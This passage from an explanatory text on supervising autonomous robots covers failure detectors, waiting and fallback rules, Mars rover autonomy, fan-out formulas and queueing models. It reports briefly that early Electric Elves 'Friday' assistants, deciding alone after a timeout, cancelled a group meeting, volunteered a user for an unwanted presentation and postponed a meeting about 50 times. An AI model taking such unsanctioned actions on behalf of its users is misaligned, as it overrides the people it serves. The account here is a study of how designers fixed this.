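The threshold caught at least 80% of the steps that needed help, as its designers had required, but only by making the robot ask most of the time. This weak result is consistent with *SAFE*, where low probability also performed poorly. The pattern of uncertainty within a step evidently contains information that a single summary number loses.

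In a separate timing test, the detector trained on step labels made an average of 0.71 requests per successful run, and the one trained on outcomes made 0.12. The outcome-trained detector would spare the supervisor most needless interruptions, but it would miss many situations where the robot needed help. Step labels take an expert's time and are partly subjective, because the expert has to judge whether a movement contributes to the task.

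*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signs of failure and needs no failure data. The first is how unusual the model's internal features are compared with its training data. The second is how much successive plans disagree. The robot makes a new plan before it has finished the old one, so the unused end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. Large and persistent differences where the plans overlap suggest that the robot no longer has a consistent plan.

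The detector tracks two signs of trouble, changing plans and unusual features, and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. In tests of two models on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each combination, changing plans helped detect robots that made jerky, erratic movements. Unusual features were better for detecting robots that repeated a failed action in a loop. The detector adds only about 2% to the computing time.

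Combining signs doesn't always improve detection. On a scale where 1 means perfect detection without false alarms, the plan comparison alone scored 0.95 on a block task with the π₀.₅ model, unusual features alone scored 0.73, and the combination scored 0.81. The combination is a sensible choice for an engineer who can't predict how the robot will fail. It still misses a robot that smoothly stops halfway through a task or doesn't follow its instruction, because both the features and the plans can look normal.

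A detector is of limited use to a supervisor if it reacts only after the failure. The main comparison in *SAFE* uses the highest warning score from the whole run, including the part after the failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, counted only alarms raised by the time of the failure. They trained their predictor on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn what leads to a failure rather than what follows one.

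They averaged the share of failures caught in time over all thresholds that gave false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs. On simulated tasks that required an entirely new skill, their predictor averaged 39%, compared with 30% for a predictor from *SAFE*. On real-robot tasks that neither had seen, their predictor averaged 26% and the *SAFE* predictor 25%. Random alarms at the start of runs would average 20%, so advance warning on an unfamiliar real task is barely better than chance so far. A language model labeled the failure times from videos, which adds some error to all these figures.

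Podolinsky and colleagues also changed how the threshold is set. The usual conformal method uses only successful runs and limits how many of them trigger an alarm, but it doesn't limit missed failures. Their method limits both, or reports that no threshold can meet both limits, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests. When it gave a threshold, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of cases, against at most 21% for an older method. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the older one had to give a threshold in all 14 tests, including the hard ones. The limits were also loose, allowing false alarms in 10% to 50% of successful runs.

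### When failures are rare

Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which failures are common. A robot good enough to work for a living fails rarely, and this changes what an alarm means. If f is the share of steps that fail, d the share of failures the detector catches and a the share of normal steps that set it off, then

share of alarms that are real = f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

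Suppose 1 step in 1,000 fails, and the detector catches 90% of failures but also raises an alarm on 1% of successful steps. In 100,000 steps, it catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 steps. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. The figures that Karli and colleagues report for their best detector imply that about 27% of the test steps needed help and that about 7% of the normal steps triggered a request. If only 1 step in 1,000 needed help and the detector's error rates stayed the same, the share of requests that were justified would fall from 80% to about 1%. Podolinsky and colleagues use the formula to calculate lower bounds of 58% to 71% on the share of their alarms that are real, but these bounds hold only where failures are at least as common as they assumed.

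For the supervisor, the number of alarms matters as much as the share that are real. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated tests, the robot makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, or 9,000 an hour. The detector in the example would therefore raise about 98 alarms an hour, 90 of them false. If each took 30 seconds to check, the supervisor would spend 49 minutes of every hour on a single robot. Alarms on neighbouring steps would often belong to the same incident, so the supervisor would be interrupted less often than this, but would still have little time for a second robot. Because only about one alarm in twelve is real, the supervisor may also start to dismiss real alarms as false.

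Catching more failures would hardly improve the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught every failure, with the same 1% false alarms, would raise it only from 8% to 9%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Waiting for two alarms in a row is one way to cut them. If the errors on successive steps were independent, false alarms would drop to 0.01%, the detector would still catch 81% of failures, and 89% of alarms would be real. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because a strange shadow that sets off one alarm will probably set off the next one too. Waiting also leaves the supervisor less time to prevent the failure.

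A robot should sometimes ask for help even when an alarm is probably false. If an alarm has an 8% chance of being real, p is about 0.92, which is within the range where the delivery robot in the earlier example should ask a supervisor who is free. Asking may no longer be the right choice when many robots send such alarms to one person. If the robot can safely wait, a designer can reduce these requests by having a slower, more accurate model check each alarm first.

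## What the robot does while it waits for an answer

A robot has to do something while it waits for an answer, even if it only stands still. What it should do depends on how soon carrying on would cause harm, how long an answer takes, and the drawbacks of the fallback, which is what the robot does if no answer comes in time. The fallback might be stopping, slowing down or carrying on with the old plan.

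NASA's Mars rover Perseverance shows how the first two can settle the matter. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the rover, reports in *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) that the navigation software checks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead. When the rover steers itself, it averages about 93 metres an hour, so it would reach a rock at that distance in just under ten minutes. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, so a signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way, and even an instant reply from an engineer would arrive about 15 minutes after the rover reached the rock.

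If harm would occur before the supervisor could answer, the supervisor can only decide in advance, by giving the robot a rule. The rule may be to stop at a rock and wait, which removes the deadline. How long the robot should wait then depends on how much is lost by standing still.

### How long to wait

Suppose a robot has stopped somewhere safe and has good reason to ask. Answers arrive at a rate of m per minute, so the chance of one in the next short moment dt is m × dt, however long the robot has already waited. An answer improves the outcome by D compared with the robot's own decision, and waiting costs w(t) per minute at time t. Waiting one more moment gains m × D × dt on average and costs w(t) × dt. The robot should therefore keep waiting while

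w(t) < m × D

With m = 0.5, D = 12 and w(t) = t, the right-hand side is 6, so the robot decides alone after 6 minutes. By then it has lost 18 units by waiting, more than the answer was worth. The rule is still correct, because the robot cannot recover those units and only about 5% of requests go unanswered for that long.

| Robot decides alone after | Average gain over deciding at once |
|---|---|
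| 1 minute | 4.4 |
| 2 minutes | 6.5 |
| 6 minutes | 8.2 |
| Never | 8.0 |

In this example, giving up too early is far worse than never giving up, provided the supervisor is there. The time limit matters more when m may be wrong. If there is initially a 10% chance that the radio link is dead, 3.6 minutes of silence raises that probability to about 40% and lowers the expected rate of answers to about 0.3 per minute. The robot should then stop waiting at 3.6 minutes instead of 6.

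The rule assumes that w(t), the penalty for waiting at time t, never falls. If it will soon fall, for instance because a rush hour is ending, the robot may do better to keep waiting until it does. If w(t) is constant, there is no best time limit, and the robot should either decide at once or wait until the person answers.

### The office assistants

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied the same problem with software assistants. Their Electric Elves project gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered people for presentations and ordered lunch. The hardest decision Friday regularly had to make was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but Friday had to estimate this from the user's location.

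The first version of the Friday agent learned from examples when to decide and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

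Five minutes was a poor limit because response times varied so much. Users took about five minutes on average at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether they wanted to present. If answers arrive at a constant rate, 63% of them come within five minutes at the workstation, but only 8% do on the handheld. The limit also didn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do, although a wrong cancellation does more harm than a wrong delay.

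Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that sets who may decide and for how long. They write H(5)A for a strategy that gives the human five minutes to decide before control passes to the agent. A strategy can also include steps that give the human more time to answer. For example, the agent Friday might ask, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and only then decide.

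They also showed that the agent should take a decision back at some point if the expected loss from leaving it with the person permanently comes to exceed the benefit of the person's better judgement. In the example above, this happens after 4 minutes. The robot should still wait until minute 6, because it can take the decision back then instead of leaving it with the person permanently. Scerri and colleagues note that differentiating the expected value of the strategy gives the best moment to do so, and with a constant answer rate and constant D this is when w(t) = m × D.

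Giving the person more time to answer is most useful when they are moderately likely to reply. The extra minutes don't help if the person is about to answer anyway or can't be reached.

The new version of Friday calculated its strategies from estimated response times and costs, and could not postpone a meeting more than three times. Over seven months in 2000, it monitored nearly 700 meetings for about ten users. For most users, it made at least half of the postponements by itself. According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the serious earlier mistakes recurred. This is encouraging, but the users were the researchers' own group, and nobody ran the two versions side by side. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early because they feared Friday would classify them as late and postpone the meeting.

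### Designing the fallback

Stopping is a safe fallback for a robot only when it is in a safe place. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a 12-metre road at 2 metres per second and loses contact with its supervisor after 8 metres. It can reach the far kerb in 2 seconds or go back in 4. If it stops and waits 30 seconds for an answer before continuing, it spends another 32 seconds in the road instead of 2. A robotaxi stopped in traffic creates a similar danger for more people.

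A better design has the robot ask at the kerb, where waiting does little harm, and the supervisor's approval covers the whole crossing. If the link fails on the way, the robot finishes the crossing unless its own sensors detect a hazard.

Another kind of fallback lets the robot continue as long as it can undo what it does. Perseverance checks its progress by comparing successive camera images, which reveals when its wheels are slipping. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 75-metre stretch so featureless that these comparisons often failed, which triggered faults on two drives. For the third drive, the planners switched off the usual protection and required one successful comparison every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover can still free itself after its wheels turn for 20 metres without moving it forward. The ground was also firm, so the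 rover was unlikely to dig itself in.

A robot can carry on with the last approved plan while it waits, as the vehicles in OPS-USERS do when they lose the ground station. This works well when the situation changes slowly, but an approval gets less reliable with age, at a rate that depends on the task. An order to search an area is probably still sensible after ten minutes, but an approval to attack may refer to a scene that no longer exists, so a designer could give it a short expiry time.

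People set limits on all these fallbacks in advance. Some users barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and Perseverance's operators mark areas that the rover must stay inside or keep out of. But such limits can stop useful work. As Perseverance climbed out of Jezero Crater, many drives ended early on a slope of loose material because the wheels slipped more than the limit allowed, even after the planners had raised it.

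### Driving on Mars

Perseverance has several driving modes, each in effect a different instruction for what to do at an obstacle. The table shows how much of its distance the rover had driven in each mode by December 2025, based on figures from Maimone and colleagues.

| Mode | At an obstacle | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | Stops | 0.6% |
| Avoid all | Steers round it, and round zones marked by planners | 75.3% |
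| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth regardless | 23.4% |

Both JPL and Maimone and colleagues also state that more than 90% of the driving was autonomous, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The higher figure may include drives on which the rover analysed the terrain but did not use the result to steer. Either figure is a large increase over the earlier rovers. According to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, Spirit and Opportunity used self-driving for about 5% of their distance, and Perseverance passed Opportunity's distance record in October 2026.

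The rover rarely uses the mode that stops at an obstacle. That makes sense if a stop can end the day's driving and the software can steer around most rocks.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes that AI had planned on Earth. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models analysed orbital images and slope data and set the waypoints, the fixed points at which the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

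The AI planning replaced work that human planners normally do before a drive. The rover's on-board software still handled the driving, so the way the rover operates without an answer didn't change. If AI planning proves reliable, it could reduce the planners' workload, but two drives are too few to compare its routes with theirs.

### Choosing rocks without the scientists

Rovers also choose some of their own scientific targets. At the end of a drive, a rover is surrounded by rocks that nobody on Earth has examined. If scientists choose one from the rover's pictures, the rover can't measure it until the next day.

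AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) avoids this delay. Scientists specify beforehand what kind of rock they want. The software looks for candidates in the rover's navigation images, selects the best matches, and aims an instrument at them. On Curiosity, the instrument is ChemCam, which vaporizes a little rock with a laser and analyzes the light given off. A second mode corrects the aim at small features such as mineral veins. Curiosity's team used AEGIS to direct ChemCam 54 times in roughly its first year of routine use, according to JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*.

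*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that the software picked the most desired material more than 93% of the time over 2.5 kilometres of unexplored ground, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without intelligent targeting. The baseline is a rover that aims without looking for anything in particular, so the result doesn't show how AEGIS compares with a scientist. A scientist might well do better than 93%, but a poor choice wastes only one measurement, and waiting for a better one would take another day. In the waiting-time rule, D is small and w(t) is large, so the rover should choose for itself.

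The early results also help the scientists with the decisions they still make themselves. Roger Wiens, who leads the team for Perseverance's laser instrument, explains in *Pew pew! Perseverance rover on Mars picks its own prize rocks* that the team can learn about unusual rocks from these results before the rover moves on. JPL describes a case in which a measurement AEGIS chose showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team wanted, so the team moved on without using a sampling cycle there.

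### Four robots underground

Mars rovers face a long but fairly predictable delay, whereas robots in a mine can lose contact without warning and regain it minutes later. The US defence research agency DARPA built such conditions into its Subterranean Challenge, which ended with a final in September 2021. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks and phones, in an unknown course of tunnels, rooms and caves. Only one person per team could supervise the robots.

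*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the entry of Team MARBLE from the University of Colorado, which came third with 18 objects found, against 23 for the top-scoring team. MARBLE used two wheeled and two legged robots that could explore without instructions. A robot out of contact kept exploring for a period the team could set beforehand, then headed back into radio range to deliver what it had found.

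Even so, the supervisor did a good deal of driving. Launching each robot took between half a minute and a little over a minute. During the run, the supervisor then took direct control five times:

- for 240 seconds, to get a robot into a narrow cave passage
- for 598 seconds, to get one through fog that its planner couldn't handle
- for 200 seconds, in a failed attempt to walk one down some stairs
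- for 24 and 21 seconds, to keep two robots from leaving the course

The interventions add up to 18 minutes. Including the launches, the supervisor spent about a third of the hour driving the robots and the rest watching video, checking the robots' reports and submitting finds to DARPA. The supervisor had to go through 21 automatic reports to score six visible objects, because ten of the reports were false and five were repeats.

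The interventions at the passage and in the fog together led to eight of the 18 finds. Six of those came from the fog according to the paper's text, but its table lists two for the fog and six for the passage. The supervisor could spend ten minutes on one robot in the fog only because the other three kept working unattended. That robot went back to exploring alone once it was through, whereas the time could have been wasted on one that needed constant help.

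The attempt on the stairs failed because the radio link kept dropping out. Direct control needs a continuous connection, so it is the first kind of help to fail when the link gets worse. Sending a goal point takes only one message, but it wouldn't have helped here because the robot's software couldn't plan a way down those stairs.

The robots passed six more objects that went unreported. Information about three of them reached the supervisor, who was too busy to notice it. The other three were in places where the robots couldn't communicate.

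Communications were better than the team had expected. The robots stayed connected over most of the area they explored, and the team used the spare capacity to send one video image per second from the legged robots. The supervisor found five objects in those images that the software had missed. The result is therefore better evidence about supervision over a fairly good link than about robots left alone for long periods, and Biggie and colleagues might have scored fewer points on a course with worse reception.

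### Choosing which questions to send

An underwater robot may have a working link that carries very little data. *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2019) points out that such a link can carry steering commands but often can't carry pictures of the scene. Many underwater robots therefore either trail a cable or follow a fixed route and deliver their data only after they return. The paper proposes sending compact maps of what the robot sees, so that a scientist can redirect it during the dive.

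The robot can also ask the scientist what is interesting, but the link has limited bandwidth, so each question must be worth sending. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2020) proposes choosing questions by regret, the value the robot loses by following its current plan instead of the plan it would follow if it knew the scientist's preferences.

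This can lead the robot to ask different questions than it would under the information-gain rule for learning weights. In an invented example, a robot can visit only one of three places. A reef is certainly worth 10 units. A patch of sponges is worth 8 if the scientist cares about sponges, which the robot considers 50% likely. A field of crabs is worth 40 if the scientist cares about crabs, which the robot considers 20% likely.

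| Question | Information gained | Average value with the answer | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 10 | 0 |
| Are sponges interesting? | 1 bit | 10 | 0 |
| Are crabs interesting? | 0.72 bits | 16 | 6 |

The question about sponges yields more information but can't change the route, because the reef is better whatever the answer. If crabs turn out to be interesting, the robot goes to them and gains 30 units over the reef, so the expected gain from asking about crabs is 6 units.

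The paper reports that choosing questions by regret can greatly increase the value a robot collects. Its model treats each thing the robot sees as either interesting or not, and the further work it proposes includes finer preferences, more realistic simulations and field trials. A robot at sea would also have to allow for late answers. If it has already left the place it asked about, even a well-chosen question may no longer affect its route.

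## One supervisor for many robots

How long a robot waits for an answer depends partly on how many other robots are waiting for one. A company with a fleet has to decide how many robots each supervisor can look after, a number roboticists call the fan-out.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor then spends on it.

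fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one supervisor can handle 10 robots, helping nine others before the first needs attention again. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes this number as an upper bound, equal to the number of interactions that fit into one neglect time (here, the 9 minutes) plus the original robot.

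Neglect time depends on what the designer counts as acceptable work. A lower standard lengthens neglect time, which raises the fan-out, while cluttered surroundings shorten it. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A fleet with a high fan-out therefore doesn't necessarily get more done.

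Fan-out also depends on the supervisor's opinion of the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the supervisor believes it can. Suppose the robot in the example can work alone for 9 minutes, but its supervisor checks on it after 4. The fan-out drops from 10 to 5, although the robot's abilities haven't changed. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed.

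The formula also assumes that the robots are identical and independent. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. If one robot can be left alone for only 3 minutes and every interaction takes a minute, the supervisor has time for three others, so the team can have at most four robots.

### When requests arrive at random

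The supervisor in the example can handle ten robots only if they need help exactly one after another. In practice, two may stop at the same moment and none for several minutes afterwards. A finite-source queue describes this situation, in which a fixed number of robots repeatedly need help from one supervisor.

Suppose neglect time still averages 9 minutes and interaction time 1 minute, but both vary at random with an exponential distribution. A working robot is then equally likely to stop in the next moment however long it has been working. Let P(n) be the share of time in which n of the ten robots are idle, either waiting or getting help. When n − 1 are idle, the other 11 − n are working, and each stops at a rate of 1/9 per minute. When n are idle, the supervisor gets one back to work at a rate of 1 per minute. Over a long period, steps up from n − 1 to n are as frequent as steps back down,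 so

P(n) = P(n − 1) × (11 − n) / 9

The weight for no idle robots is set to 1, and the weights for one to ten idle robots are then 1.111, 1.111, 0.988, 0.768, 0.512, 0.285, 0.126, 0.042, 0.009 and 0.001. The eleven weights add up to 5.954. There are therefore no idle robots 1/5.954 of the time, or 16.8%, and the supervisor is busy the other 83.2%.

The supervisor therefore completes 0.832 interactions a minute, and each of the ten robots gets one every 10/0.832 = 12.0 minutes. The robot works for 9 of those minutes and is idle for about 3, waiting for about 2 and getting help for 1. If the robots needed help in perfect turn, each would be idle for only the 1 minute of help.

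Robots often wait even though the supervisor has free time, because that time comes when no robot needs attention and can't be saved for later. The same calculation gives these results for other fleets.

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Idle time per request | Robots working on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 7 | 64% | 2.0 minutes | 5.7 |
| 8 | 71% | 2.3 minutes | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 3.0 minutes | 7.5 |
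| 12 | 92% | 4.1 minutes | 8.3 |

Adding robots still increases the total work done, but each new robot adds less than the one before. A company might accept a twelfth robot if its robots are cheap and stop where they do no harm, but might not if they stop in traffic.

If a few requests take very long, like the ten minutes that Team MARBLE's supervisor spent on one robot in the fog, the others wait longer than the exponential model predicts. One task can also lead to another. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US Navy simulation in which the supervisor has a vehicle identify a contact and then, if the contact is hostile, assigns another vehicle to attack it. The researchers model the supervisor, the software and the vehicles as a network of queues, in which a finished task can join the next queue or return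 to an earlier one.

False alarms shorten the neglect time as much as real problems do, so a detector with fewer false alarms can raise the fan-out even if the robot works no better.

### Problems nobody has noticed

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divide a vehicle's waiting into three parts. It waits in the queue while the supervisor deals with another vehicle. It waits during the interaction itself, while the supervisor works out what to do. And it waits when it has a problem that the supervisor hasn't noticed, which they call a loss of situation awareness. The basic formula already includes the second part, so they add the other two:

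fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1

They measured all three in an experiment with 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones on two half-hour missions. The drones had routes and targets from the start, and the person changed the plan when something unexpected happened. The people were in four groups of three, and each group used a different decision aid. The simplest aid was a table of times, and the most automated one armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

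Unnoticed problems accounted for 264 seconds of waiting on average, compared with 82 for interaction and 35 for queueing. They made up 63% of the waiting on the calmer mission and 72% on the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits for the busier mission, the estimated capacity fell by 36% with the most automated aid and by up to 67% with the others.

One aid seems to have made matters worse. It highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested schedule changes to spread out the work. Its users kept trying to perfect the schedule, missed problems in the meantime, and then faced long queues late in the busier mission.

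Only three people used each aid, so differences between the aids could easily be differences between people, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing. The software also couldn't observe attention directly. It counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the person was doing nothing else, so it may have counted problems that the person had seen and was silently thinking about.

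Another difficulty with the revised formula is that waits depend on fleet size. In the queue above, a fleet of ten has an average queueing time of 2 minutes, so the formula gives 9/3 + 1 = 4 robots even if the supervisor notices everything. For a fleet of four, the average is only 0.36 minutes, which gives 7.6. The result matches the actual fleet size only at about six robots. Cummings and Mitchell intended the formula as an upper limit, not an exact forecast, but an engineer who applies it to waits from a pilot project should check that the pilot fleet was about the size the formula recommends.

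### How firm the 70% limit is

Researchers often recommend keeping a supervisor's utilization, the share of time spent busy with tasks, below 70%. In the queue above, this limit allows seven robots, because an eighth raises utilization to 71%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance was significantly worse above 70%. Evidence for a similar limit goes back at least to 1978, when Schmidt used a queueing model of air traffic control and found that delays grew rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy.

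Part of this is simple arithmetic and would apply equally to a machine. For a large fleet whose robots each ask rarely, the average wait with exponential times is

wait = interaction time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the utilization. With one-minute interactions, the wait is 1.5 minutes at 60%, 2.3 at 70%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. It rises ever more steeply, but nothing special happens at 70%. A company whose robots can safely wait ten minutes could accept 85%, while one whose robots block traffic might need to stay below 50%.

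People also seem to get slower to notice problems when they are busy. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that higher utilization went with longer waits caused by inattention. Adding this relation to their simulation made its predictions for other team structures more accurate. A queue model that assumes a perfectly attentive supervisor therefore underestimates waits when the supervisor is busy, but the finding doesn't establish a threshold at 70% either.

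Utilization is also a crude measure, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge, because it counts all busy time equally. A supervisor who answers thirty unrelated questions in an hour may be as busy as one who handles a single long problem, but has to understand a new situation thirty times. Olsen and Goodrich think this reorientation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. It is therefore best to use the 70% figure as a warning sign when planning a fleet, and then to test the plan on the actual task.

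### Whom to help first

When several robots are waiting, someone has to pick an order. Suppose three requests are waiting when the supervisor becomes free.

| Robot | Asked | Help needed | Loss per minute until fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 6 minutes | 3 |
| B | Second | 1 minute | 2 |
| C | Third | 2 minutes | 5 |

First come, first served loses 77 units, because C waits behind a long job. Helping the most urgent robot first, in the order C, A, B, loses 52. A third rule divides each robot's loss per minute by the minutes of help it needs, then ranks the robots from highest to lowest. This gives the order C, B, A and a loss of 43, the lowest possible for these three robots.

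An index is a score calculated for each robot without reference to the others, then used to rank them. The simple index above works when only the accumulated loss changes during the wait. Often, though, a battery runs down or a blocked path clears by itself. Mathematicians call this a restless bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, in which a player chooses which machine to play while the others keep changing.

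Finding the best order for helping the robots exactly means considering every combination of their conditions. Ten robots with five possible conditions each have nearly ten million combinations. An index rule avoids this by assigning a hypothetical penalty to each minute of the supervisor's attention. A robot's index is the penalty at which helping it now and leaving it until later would be equally good, and the supervisor goes to the robot with the highest index. For these ten robots, the rule requires at most 50 values instead of nearly ten million. The resulting order is often good but not always the best.

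The ranking can still go wrong if the measure of need is poor. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a bad wheel. If the software ranks robots by lack of progress, it will keep sending the supervisor to this one, although it may be best to abandon it. Showing the robots in rotation avoids this problem but may leave an urgent case waiting. Letting the supervisor choose can produce better selections, but choosing takes time and gets harder as the fleet grows.

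People may also misjudge how many robots they can handle. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, had people direct two, four, six or eight simulated vehicles that fetched objects from a maze. Participants scored a point for each object and lost one for each vehicle still inside when the eight minutes ran out. Scores were highest with four to six vehicles. With eight, people could have left two outside, but on average they sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. They also sent too many in towards the end and tried to get them out in the last minute, often too late. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, look at how software could help operators allocate their attention better.

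For robots that are still learning, the order of help also affects what they learn, which becomes important when interventions serve as training data.

### When the supervisor has to walk

A supervisor has to fix some problems in person. For example, small robots that drive between rows of crops can get stuck behind fallen plants, and the supervisor has to walk over and clear the way. Walking to one robot changes the supervisor's distance to the others, which scoring each robot separately doesn't account for.

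*Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) describes software that plans a whole route for a supervisor who walks between stuck robots. The software estimates how much further each robot would get with help, subtracts a penalty for walking time, and chooses the route with the best total. The supervisor goes to the first robot on that route, and the software then plans again.

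They compared this with simpler rules on a simulated farm where robots failed often. The task ended when every robot had finished and the supervisor had returned. The table gives the average number of time steps over five fields with ten runs each.

| Rule | 4 robots | 6 robots | 9 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate gain | 1,272 | 1,190 | 1,050 |
| Furthest from finishing | 1,097 | 1,010 | 987 |
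| Gittins index | 1,077 | 967 | 849 |
| Closest robot | 1,060 | 929 | 858 |
| Planned route | 1,043 | 906 | 816 |

The Gittins index is a classic way to rank options that don't change while left alone. Here it compares the gain from reaching a robot with the time it takes to get there.

Route planning was fastest for every fleet size, but its lead over the best simple rule was only about 2% with four robots and 4% with nine. A farmer without the software would get most of the benefit by going to the closest stuck robot. The planned route was slower in the first half of the task, at least in the six-robot fleet whose progress Ji and colleagues plot. It left some robots waiting so that the whole fleet would finish sooner, which would be a bad choice if a waiting robot were in danger.

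With planned routes, increasing the fleet from four to nine robots cut the time by only 22%. In all three fleets, the supervisor spent at least 97% of the time away from the control centre, walking or helping robots, so extra robots could do little to remove that bottleneck.

### What a staffing ratio leaves out

Cummings and Mitchell review earlier simulations in which one person controlled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. The ranges are wide because the tasks and levels of automation differed. Ratios from working fleets are no easier to compare. For example, Serve claims several deliveries per supervisor, but that ratio is little help in judging how long a stuck robot waits.

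The law can also set the ratio of robots to supervisors. ASSURE (2021), a report by a drone-safety research alliance, describes a US rule, in force at the time, that barred one person from operating several commercial or public-safety drones at once. A one-to-one ratio under such a rule is not evidence of how many drones a person could handle.

Two companies with exactly the same ratio of robots to supervisors can have very different waits. Suppose one company gives each supervisor seven robots of their own, and another has ten supervisors share 70 robots, with the same average times as before.

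| Arrangement | Average wait on an ordinary day | Average wait if all robots ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, 7 robots | 58 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Ten supervisors sharing 70 robots | 3 seconds | 3 minutes |

Sharing almost eliminates the ordinary wait, because ten supervisors are rarely all busy at once. It doesn't change the last column, where each supervisor has seven robots to get through either way. The second company could have excellent monthly averages and still do as badly as the first when something affects the whole fleet.

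### When every robot asks at once

The queue model assumes that robots run into trouble independently. For the ten-robot fleet, it predicts that all ten will be idle at once for a total of about 15 seconds a day. But a flooded district, a faulty software update or a power cut, such as the San Francisco blackout that stalled robotaxis, can stop the whole fleet together.

If all ten robots ask at once and each answer takes exactly one minute, the first waits 0 minutes, the second 1 and the last 9. The average is

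(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) / 10 = 4.5 minutes

That is more than twice the average wait on an ordinary day. Improving the robots can make the longest wait longer, because each supervisor can then be given more of them. If engineers raise the neglect time from 9 minutes to 99, the fan-out formula allows 100 robots per supervisor, and when all of them need help at once, the last waits 99 minutes.

The cause may also persist after the first round of answers. If a flood reduces the neglect time to 2 minutes, each robot soon sends another request, and the fan-out falls from 10 to 3. With ten robots still on the street, the supervisor is almost always busy, each request takes about 8 minutes to resolve, and only two robots are working on average.

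Adding a second supervisor for the ten robots cuts the average wait from 4.5 minutes to 2 and the longest from 9 to 4, but each supervisor would then be busy only 49% of the time on an ordinary day. Staff who do other work and can switch over quickly would be cheaper, but they would need to practise often enough to understand the robots when called on.

A single answer can also serve many robots. If all ten need to know whether a street is closed, the supervisor can answer once and the software can pass it on, which takes one minute instead of ten. But a wrong answer reaches all ten just as quickly, and some of the robots may be facing a different obstacle that looks the same. Sending the answer to one robot first, and to the rest after that one has got through, would limit the damage but add a short delay.

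Finally, robots can decide more for themselves as the queue grows. In the earlier example with a perfect supervisor, if a long queue raises the penalty for a request from 2 to 6, a robot that is 95% sure of its plan goes ahead instead of asking.

This is riskier than it appears when the robots are all waiting for the same reason. Whatever stopped them is probably unusual, and their estimates of whether they are right are least reliable in unusual conditions. If ten robots act on the same false estimate, they all make the same mistake. A safer design gives robots more freedom only for actions that do little harm if wrong, such as turning back or pulling over out of the way, and keeps the supervisor's time for robots that can't take such an action.

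## How well people judge when they supervise

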